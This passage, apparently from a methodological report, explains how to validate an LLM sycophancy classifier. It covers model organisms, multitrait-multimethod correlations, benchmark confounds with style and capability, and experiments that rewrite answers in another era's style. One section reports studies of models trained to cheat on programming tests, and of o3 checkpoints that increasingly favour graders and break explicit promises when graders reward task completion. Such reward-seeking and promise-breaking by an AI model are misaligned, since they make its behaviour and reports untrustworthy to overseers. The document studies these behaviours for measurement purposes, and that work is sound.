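Julian Minder and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning also leaves readable traces in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method compares the activations of an organism and its base model at the start of ordinary web passages, then translates the average difference into words. These words can reveal the purpose of the training even though the passages are unrelated to it. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to organisms that had learned a cake-baking quirk from synthetic documents,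 roughly a quarter of the words related to the quirk. For the medical organisms, almost none related to the bias.

These traces matter most for a metric that uses activations, because it might detect that a model has been trained on flattery even in a conversation where the model flatters nobody. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing chat data into the training data to reduce the traces. For a metric that uses only text, this could do more harm than good, since Wang and colleagues found that it made the organisms' writing more distinctive. The team should choose its training method to suit the type of metric.

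### Whether an installed trait resembles a natural one

Model organisms made by prompting avoid the marks of fine-tuning, but they tend to exaggerate the trait. A model prompted to flatter may call every poem a masterpiece, while an ordinary sycophantic model might leave out its main criticism or give up a correct answer after the user objects twice. A metric could detect the exaggerated flattery and miss the subtler behaviour, which is a form of construct underrepresentation.

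Exaggerating a trait makes the test easier, even when the trained behaviour is the same as the one found in ordinary models. Suppose a metric responds only weakly to sycophancy. Its score is 0.3T + e, where T is the level of sycophancy, e is noise, and each has a variance of 1 within a group. If an organism is 6 units more sycophantic than its baseline, the gap in scores is 1.8 points, d is about 1.7 and AUC is 0.89. If two ordinary models differ by half a unit, d is about 0.14 and AUC is 0.54, barely better than guessing. Failing to detect a blatant organism is therefore strong evidence against a metric, provided that the organism really shows the trait and the baseline doesn't. Passing is weaker evidence that the metric will work on ordinary models.

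An organism can also behave correctly for the wrong reason. A model that agrees with every statement will agree with users who are wrong, but its agreement doesn't depend on what the user believes. Wang and colleagues measured how often their medical organisms gave the biased answer when the relevant patient characteristic was present and when it was absent, and accepted an organism only if the first rate was high and the second low. The sycophancy team could apply the same rule by asking its organism about false claims with and without the user's opinion.

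Some evidence suggests that a metric validated on model organisms can work on traits that nobody installed directly. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure how much four Claude models favoured themselves in decisions, and got the same ranking as an earlier Anthropic test. But they had given Bloom example transcripts that imitated the earlier test, so the two methods were not independent.

Højmark and colleagues have stronger evidence. They applied their measure to two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests but had not trained to follow a grader's taste in coding style. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

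They also tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Earlier research had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased during this run, which gave an independent reason to expect reward-seeking to rise. The gap in favour of the grader did grow on average, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one task, a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

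The checkpoints share a developer and a training run, so they are much more alike than two public releases, but the later ones were also more capable. If a model's slight tendency to favour the grader stayed the same while the model got better at learning from the documents, the measured gap could still grow. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the rise.

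The sycophancy team could rely less on extreme cases by making organisms with different amounts of the trait. With prompts, it could ask for slight, moderate or heavy flattery and have people rank the results without seeing the instructions. With fine-tuning, it could blend the trained model's weights with those of the base model, as Wang and colleagues did. In one medical organism, keeping 80% of the weight change from fine-tuning left the biased behaviour about as frequent as before, but keeping 60% or less brought it below the researchers' threshold. Blending weakens unrelated effects of training as well as the trait, so either might explain a falling score. Having people rank the same answers that the metric scored would show how much of the trait remained at each step.

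## Whether the metric is distinct from style, length and capability

Besides building model organisms, the sycophancy team can check what its classifier's scores correlate with across ordinary releases. If the classifier measures sycophancy, its scores should correlate with other measures of sycophancy much more than with answer length, formatting or general capability.

### Two traits, two methods

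In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure at least two traits, each in at least two ways. Two scores may agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same kind of instrument. Agreement that comes from the instrument is called a method effect, and researchers can't detect it if they use only one method.

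Suppose the team measures sycophancy and caution (the tendency to refuse requests and add warnings) in models from one era. It measures each trait twice, once with an LLM judge that reads open-ended answers and once with multiple-choice questions that need no judge. The correlations across models might look like this.

| | Sycophancy, judge | Caution, judge | Sycophancy, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
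| Caution, judge | 0.55 | | |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Caution, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two values of 0.50 compare different methods of measuring the same trait. If they were near zero, the team would have no evidence that the judge and the questions measure the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, set out Campbell and Fiske's three other requirements:

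1. The same trait under different methods should correlate more highly than different traits under different methods. Here 0.50 exceeds 0.10, so the metrics pass.
2. The same trait under different methods should also correlate more highly than different traits under the same method. The multiple-choice questions pass, at 0.20, but the judge fails, at 0.55.
3. The correlations between traits should follow a similar pattern under each method. With two traits there is only one such correlation per method, and 0.55 is a long way from 0.20.

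A simple model gives an estimate of how much variance the judge adds to its scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and noise, and the trait accounts for half of the variance. Scores for different traits from different methods then correlate at 0.5 × ρ, where ρ is the real correlation between sycophancy and caution. The observed correlation of 0.10 therefore implies that ρ is 0.2. When the same judge scores both traits, the correlation is 0.55, so the judge must add the other 0.45. Under this model, nearly half of the variance in the judge's sycophancy scores would come from something that also affects its caution scores, such as the length of the answer.

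Few applied researchers measure everything with two methods, so Rönkkö and Cho wrote their guideline mainly for studies that use one. They found that authors in three organisational research journals usually used the term "discriminant validity" without defining it, and that no study treated it as a matter of degree. They define two measures as having discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things. The absolute value matters because a metric that correlates at −1 with another is as redundant as one that correlates at +1.

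The correction matters because noise hides overlap. The classical version is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

If a sycophancy metric correlates 0.60 with a capability score, and their reliabilities are 0.65 and 0.70, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.89. The two looked fairly distinct only because both were noisy. The team can estimate reliability by scoring each model on two halves of the prompts and comparing the scores.

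Rönkkö and Cho recommend two techniques based on confirmatory factor analysis. One puts a confidence interval around the correlation between the underlying factors, and the other compares the fit of competing models. The team will rarely have enough releases for either, but it can still use the definition. The correction removes random noise but leaves method effects in place. In the worked table, correcting the judge's correlation of 0.55 for noise would raise it to 0.58, although the real correlation between the traits is 0.2.

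### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on all of them and labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

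They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely better than the median one. The other four mostly measured whether a model answered in the expected format. One of these required single-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had answers of more than one word, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48, benchmarks with the same capability label ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. On average, agreement within a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability.

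One label can cover several behaviours, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Their "unsafe behaviour" label, for example, covers a sycophancy test and a test of hazardous knowledge, and there is little reason to expect the two to rank models alike. If the sycophancy team's metric had a low correlation with another team's sycophancy benchmark, one of the metrics might be poor, or the two teams might have defined sycophancy differently.

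By contrast, the capability benchmarks labelled "knowledge" agreed with those labelled "reasoning" about as well as they agreed with one another, so the scores give little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities.

#### A bias score that follows reasoning

A benchmark can also correlate more strongly with benchmarks under a rival label than with those under its own. To test for this, the researchers calculated a relabelling statistic, which is the benchmark's average absolute correlation with the rival group minus its average absolute correlation with its own group. A positive value means that its correlations are stronger, on average, with the rival group.

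For accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

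#### Agreement that comes from the method

Several of the bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If they measured racial bias and gender bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between different benchmarks' scores for the same group. The benchmarks therefore fall far short of Campbell and Fiske's second requirement.

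The researchers also used a regression across pairs of benchmarks to compare the effects of a shared label and a shared scoring format. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, exact match and LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label. Whether an LLM judge scored both benchmarks therefore predicted their agreement better than whether both claimed to measure the same thing.

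That result is striking but hard to interpret. The regression covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, but only refusal benchmarks used LLM judges, and all but one of them did. Any two LLM-judged benchmarks were therefore also both refusal benchmarks, and only the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark could help separate the effect of format from the effect of measuring refusal. It grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal, which supports the researchers' reading, but it is a single case. The comparison of race and gender scores is better evidence of method effects.

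The results on four benchmarks hardly changed when a Llama model replaced the default judge, a Qwen model. One judge's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though LLM judges may share quirks.

#### Refusal and over-refusal

The labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" separated well. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second, with an average correlation of −0.42. The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved predictions more for this pair of labels than for any other. However, the shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, so some of that improvement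 may come from the correlation being negative.

A general readiness to refuse would explain much of the pattern, since it improves a model's score on one test and worsens it on the other. Even so, neither score can replace the other. The sycophancy team could use the same design by adding a measure of unwarranted criticism. A model that never praises anything would do well on the sycophancy classifier but badly on the new measure.

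#### The check on older and newer models

Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The table gives five of their nine results.

| Result | All 53 models | 27 older models | 26 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a label, capability minus safety | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
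| Coefficient for a shared LLM-judge format, minus that for a shared label | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| BBQ accuracy, relabelling from bias to reasoning | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| OR-Bench, relabelling from over-refusal to a capability | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Eight of the nine results held in both halves. The exception was OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that the researchers included as a control because they expected it to keep its label. Its statistic stayed negative, but with half as many models, the confidence interval included zero.

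This check reduces the risk that changes between eras produced the results, but doesn't remove it, because each half still covers more than a year of releases. The older half runs from Llama 2 in July 2023 to o1-mini in September 2024.

A more basic limit is that the analysis did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise or lower scores on many benchmarks at once. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future work subtract the part of each benchmark score that the main common component predicts.

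### Separating sycophancy from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had measured this component directly in an earlier study, *Safetywashing*. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then correlated this score with safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher meant safer.

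| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Answering when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Declining to guess when it does not | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
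| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were more closely correlated with capability than capability benchmarks typically are with each other. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, reports that around half of safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues were concerned about the possibility of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

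The two BBQ rows help explain the later finding about reasoning. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds of question, so half of their BBQ score came from questions that test reading comprehension.

This sycophancy benchmark had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, perhaps because a weak model often fails to notice what the user believes and so can't repeat it. Ren and colleagues count this as a low correlation, because a developer could not improve the score just by making a model more capable. Rönkkö and Cho use the absolute value of the correlation, and by that measure the benchmark was about as closely related to capability as the capability benchmarks were to one another.

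The direction of this relationship can vary. When Çelebi and colleagues tested whether models gave in to a false expert, larger models usually gave in less than smaller ones from the same family. The team developing the metric therefore can't base its expected correlation on a study that used different models and a different test.

The scoring rule alone can determine whether a metric correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the same multiple-choice questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of models that differ in knowledge.

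#### A model with size built in

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate capability from scale and from the peculiarities of each test. The data were 4,395 open models' scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. In simplified form, the method has two equations:

score on a subtask = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to that subtask

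capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relationship between capability and accuracy.

Size accounted for part of the agreement between subtasks. Their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that size alone predicted. A standard factor analysis, without the size equation or the transformation, produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. The full method produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

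The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns kept the transformation but left out the size equation, the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity. The full method also predicted 12 of 19 held-out subtasks better than a rival method using principal components, but the average improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the subtasks measured safety, so the results can't show how much of a sycophancy score is due to size.

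The team can borrow the idea in a simpler form. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree among models of equal capability:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two measures, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. If the classifier correlates 0.5 with human ratings of sycophancy, and each correlates −0.6 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, so controlling for capability would remove more than half of the apparent agreement.

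That doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is poor. A capable model may give in to users less because it knows the answer, in which case controlling for capability also removes a real difference in sycophancy. The team should report both figures, and should be most concerned if the classifier's scores correlate with capability much more strongly than the human ratings do.

### When models describe themselves

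A questionnaire would be an easy second method to run, but its answers may not match how models behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as flattery and needless disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers formed five traits, each with an internal reliability of at least 0.93.

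Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models. A panel of three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
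| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly useless for predicting the ratings from either group. This was clearest for guardedness. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, but models that called themselves guarded did not seem guarded to the raters. A stable, internally consistent score can therefore be almost unrelated to the behaviour it is named after. The behavioural evidence came from only 20 prompts, and a wider set might have produced better agreement.

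Results for responsiveness, roughly the quality of being an engaged and adaptable assistant, suggest that the sycophancy team could be misled if it checks its metric only against another automated measure. Self-report agreed much better with the judges than with people (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), and differences in length and formatting did not explain this. A team that compared only the two automated measures could have found a correlation of 0.53 and never checked either against people.

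The judges also relied heavily on length when they rated verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras had asked about unrequested elaboration, and a long answer to a difficult question doesn't necessarily contain any.

### Which correlations the team should calculate

For its own classifier, the team could choose comparisons such as these and write down its predictions before looking at the scores.

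| Compare the classifier with | What this checks | Expected correlation within an era |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of sycophancy for the same answers | Same trait, different method | High |
| How often the model gives in to a false expert on multiple-choice questions | Part of the same trait, with no prose to score | Positive |
| A warmth score from a classifier built the same way | Related trait, same method | Lower than with human ratings |
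| Unwarranted criticism of good work | Opposite failure | Negative, but well short of −1 |
| Words per answer | Length | About the same as for human ratings |
| Headings, bullet points and bold text per 100 words | Formatting | About the same as for human ratings |
| General capability score | Capability | About the same as for human ratings |

Praise makes responses longer, and sycophancy may really vary with capability, so the last three predictions are not simply zero. If human ratings of sycophancy correlate 0.2 with length but the classifier's scores correlate 0.7 with length, the classifier is probably giving length too much weight.

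#### Why eras must be kept apart

All of these correlations should come from models of the same era. With equal numbers of older and newer models, the correlation across both eras is

pooled r = (r + d₁d₂/4) / √((1 + d₁²/4)(1 + d₂²/4))

where r is the correlation within each era, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the eras on the two measures, in standard deviations. For instrument B, the pure style detector described earlier, r is 0 and the gaps are 1.41 and 2, which gives its misleading correlation of 0.41 with the trait.

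Pooling eras can also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose it wrongly gives longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and score within each era. Suppose also that newer models' answers are 2 standard deviations longer and score 2 standard deviations lower. The pooled correlation is then −0.25, and the team would conclude that the classifier slightly penalises long answers.

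The team can use both eras without this problem by subtracting each era's average from the scores of its models and correlating what remains. It should also check each era separately, in case the classifier's scores track human ratings in one and length in the other.

#### How precise the answers can be

With 12 models from each era and a correlation of 0.6 after this subtraction, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.81. With so few models, it is also hard to show that a metric is unrelated to another variable. Even if the measured correlation with length were exactly zero, the interval would run from −0.41 to 0.41, so a substantial correlation would still be possible.

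Related models widen these intervals further. If n models come in families of m, and members of a family correlate at ρ₁ on one measure and ρ₂ on the other, the effective number of models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

For 24 models in families of three, with both correlations at 0.7, this is about 12. The interval around 0.6 then runs from 0 to 0.88.

Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families instead of individual models when they calculated intervals for their correlations. The team could do the same, although the method becomes unreliable with few families. The team could also leave out each family in turn. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models, the verbosity trait changed considerably. Contreras also estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as the study had.

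The team may be able to reach that number. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores so others can compare a new benchmark with the existing ones, and most of the 53 models are free to download. If the team ran its own prompts on all 53, the interval around a correlation of 0.6 would narrow to between 0.39 and 0.75, without adjusting for models that belong to the same family.

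## Experiments that vary trait and style separately

Correlations among existing releases depend on which combinations of sycophancy and style those releases have. Models that flatter briefly or criticise at length may be rare in both eras. The team can learn more by producing such combinations itself and seeing how the classifier scores them.

### The crossed design

The original comparison is between older models, which are more sycophantic and write in the older style, and newer models, which are less sycophantic and write in the newer style. A crossed design adds candid older models and flattering newer ones. The simplest way to fill all four groups is to run every model twice, once with an instruction to flatter and once with an instruction to be candid. People then rate a sample of the answers to confirm that the older and newer models are about equally sycophantic under each instruction.

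Instrument A responds only to the trait, B only to style, and C to both equally. Suppose the flattering and candid groups differ by 2 units of sycophancy, and the older and newer groups by 2 units of style. If the newer, candid group scores zero, the average scores are as follows.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, flattering | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Older, candid | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Newer, flattering | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
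| Newer, candid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The known-groups test compares only the first row with the last, where A and B have the same gap and C has the largest. Each instrument's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 within a group, which gives these values of Cohen's d:

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and flattering against newer and candid | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Flattering against candid, same era | 1.41 | 0 | 1.0 |
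| Older against newer, same amount of flattery | 0 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

The second and third rows show what each instrument responds to. B doesn't respond to flattery at all, and half of C's separation comes from style. The crossed design provides a separate gap for estimating each of the weights a and b in the score equation, S = aT + bZ + e, while the original test provides only one gap for both.

The four groups also show whether the classifier detects flattery equally well in older and newer models. If d between flattering and candid answers is 1.4 for older models but 0.5 for newer ones, the newer models may flatter in words that the classifier misses. The average score could then fall even if newer models flatter as much as older ones.

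The comparison between flattering and candid answers is fairly precise because each model serves as its own control. The comparison between eras involves different models, so it is less precise and includes any effect of capability as well as style. The team should measure length and formatting in all four groups, in case the instruction to flatter changed them.

The design also relies on people's ratings to establish that two groups are equally sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an LLM rated flattery and agreement separately in 10,022 conversations, and four research assistants rated a random subset. On yes-or-no questions about the conversations, the LLM agreed with the research assistants more often than they agreed with one another. The paper shows that this could happen if the LLM were right about 93% of the time and a person about 84%. But that calculation assumes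 that the raters' errors are independent. If people and the LLM both mistake warm prose for flattery, they will often agree on the wrong answer.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) ran a crossed experiment on how people react to sycophancy. Their 224 participants discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced one, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. Moving towards the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and increased trust in it. Testing only complimentary chatbots would have led to the wrong conclusion about neutral ones.

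Sun and Wang studied trust, but the team could score the same four kinds of conversation with its classifier. It would first need to separate praise from register. The complimentary manner combined explicit praise with a conversational register, and the neutral manner combined no praise with a formal one, so a difference in scores could come from either.

### Rewriting answers in another era's style

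The team can also have a model rewrite a 2024 answer in the style of 2026, keeping every judgement and piece of advice, and then score the result with the classifier. If the classifier measures sycophancy, the score should hardly change.

These experiments are difficult because models change more than they are asked to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for reward models, which score answers during training. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its score, but typos should. When GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered its score by 2 points.

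Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into a review that began with a vowel, and this also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions lack typos, so comparing them gives the right answer, zero. For the sycophancy classifier, the calculation for a 2024 answer would be

style effect = S(rewritten in 2026 style, then back in 2024 style) − S(rewritten in 2026 style)

As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

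They then tested several leading reward models. Length appeared to have a much larger effect when they simply compared the scores of long and short answers than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. A correlation between a classifier's scores and answer length can therefore reveal a fault, but it can also make the fault look larger than it is.

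Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effects on the score are additive. Correcting typos meets the first condition, but changing a text's style from one era's to another's may not. Older prose is more formal and hedged, so a model might soften a criticism when rewriting into the older style and sharpen it when rewriting into the newer one. The two rewrites would then differ in sycophancy as well as style.

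People should therefore compare the versions without knowing which is which, and check that the praise, agreement and criticism are still there. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes an automated check that could screen the rewrites first. An LLM receives both versions and a list of the elements that make up the intended attribute, and passes the rewrite only if that attribute has changed noticeably and nothing else has. The sycophancy classifier can't be used for this check because it is what's being tested. Human checks are also imperfect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested crowd workers and experts on deliberately flawed answers and reported a worrying bias in how they treated factual errors.

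Editing only one set of answers can create a false difference between two chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of chatbots' effects on people, used the same version of GPT-4o for a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot. A second LLM call removed any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, but the sycophantic answers had no second pass. This was a sensible way to make a neutral chatbot, but a classifier tested on these conversations could separate the two by traces of the editing. Sending both sets of answers through an editing step would reduce that risk.

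A classifier that gave every answer a score of 50 would pass the rewriting test, because style would not affect its scores, but it could not detect flattery. The team therefore also needs a test in which a model adds or removes flattery without changing the style. Rewording also leaves much of a model's recognisable style in place, so passing the rewriting test shows only that the scores do not depend on the habits that the rewrites changed.

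### A baseline that uses only style

The team can train a second program only on style features, such as the number of words, headings, list items and contractions in an answer. If this baseline separates the eras as well as the classifier does, a program can pass the known-groups test without any information about sycophancy. In Rudnicka and Juzek's essays, word count alone did slightly better than the hypothetical classifier.

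A strong baseline shows that style would have been enough to pass the test, but the classifier may have used something else. The team can check this by comparing models within one era. If the classifier's scores follow the baseline's more closely than they follow human ratings of sycophancy, the classifier is probably relying on style.

Liu (2026) similarly asked whether Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, was just a test of style. Liu used logistic regression on about 140,000 votes to study why models win. Even a strong relationship between style and votes could be partly legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

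If the baseline uses too few features, it will do badly and give false reassurance about the classifier. If the features include exclamation marks or phrases such as "great question", the baseline will detect some flattery, and a good classifier will look redundant. The team should also test the baseline on releases that were not in its training data, for the same reason as with the classifier.

### Leaving out developers and eras

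A classifier trained on labelled answers may have learned the habits of particular developers' models. To check, the team can train it on answers from all developers but one, measure how well its scores agree with human ratings of the remaining developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. The team can run the same check across time, for instance by training on answers from 2024 and 2025 and testing on those from 2026. If the correlation with human ratings is 0.6 for developers included in the training data and 0.1 for those left out, the classifier has mostly learned the styles of particular developers' models.

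The team should judge the result by how well the classifier agrees with human judgments within the group it left out. If the team checked only whether the 2024 models still scored higher than the 2026 models, a classifier that detects only style could pass again. Leaving out one developer also doesn't control for habits shared across the industry, because the classifier can learn them from the other developers' models.

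*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of sycophancy in relationship advice, comes close to this kind of test. It compared LLM judges' scores with human scores for answers from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate on GPT-5 Mini's answers than on its own. GPT-5 Mini also agreed with people more on its own answers than on Gemini 3 Flash's, especially about indirect language.

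A judge's familiarity with its own output could explain the second result but not the first. Gemini's answers may have been harder to score. Either way, a team that validated either judge only on GPT-5 Mini's answers would have overestimated its accuracy on Gemini's. The comparison covers only two models from the same period, so it can't show how accuracy changes between periods.

### Prompts that leave no room for sycophancy

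Some prompts give a model no opinion to agree with and no work to praise, such as a request to explain how tides work. If sycophancy is absent from both eras' answers, the gap in average scores reduces to

gap on neutral prompts = b × (difference in style)

A good classifier should show almost no gap between the 2024 and 2026 models on neutral prompts. If the 2024 models score 4 points higher on those prompts and 15 points higher on ordinary ones, style may account for about 4 of the 15 points.

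The estimate assumes that style differs between the eras by the same amount on both kinds of prompt. A model might use headings to explain tides but not to comfort someone after a divorce. The classifier could also score all neutral answers near zero, which would hide any effect of style on answers in the middle of the scale. Some prompts that look neutral can also elicit flattery. A model that opens its explanation with "What a fascinating question!" is flattering the user, at least under definitions that include praise.

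Pairing each neutral prompt with a version that invites sycophancy helps with these problems. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses such pairs to train models. One version is an ordinary multiple-choice question, and in the other the user also mentions liking a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The team could ask for open-ended answers to both versions and score them. Answers to the ordinary versions should score similarly in both eras, while answers to the other versions should score higher for models that give in more.

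The team could begin by scoring Rudnicka and Juzek's essays on health misinformation, which doesn't require running any models. If the older essays scored much higher, it would be hard to attribute the difference to sycophancy.

### Adjusting for style statistically

If the team can't run new prompts, it can try to subtract the effect of style by regression. Chatbot Arena provides the best-known example. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the research group that then ran the site separated style from substance in its rankings. The standard ranking gives each model a strength, β, and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which model will win a vote. LMSYS added four style features:

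chance that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, z is the difference between the two answers' values, divided by their sum and then put on a common scale, and γ is the feature's effect on the vote. Estimating γ separately should make β depend less on style.

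Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. A team that adjusted for lists alone would therefore attribute some of the effect of length to lists.

The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
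|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Across all prompts, the three oldest of the 20 models that LMSYS listed rose the most. They were Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4, dated between November 2023 and February 2024. One would expect this if newer models had adopted a style that voters liked. The pattern has exceptions. For example, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from April 2024 fell seven places.

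For the sycophancy classifier, the team would regress each answer's score on its style features, with a separate term for each model, and see how much of the gap between eras remains. LMSYS points out that this kind of analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and adjusting for length would then remove some of the difference in quality.

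Regression also needs the eras to overlap in style. If nearly every 2024 model writes in one style and nearly every 2026 model in another, the data contain little information about how either era's models would score in the other's style. When style and era correlate at 0.95, including both in a regression makes the standard error of the era gap about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

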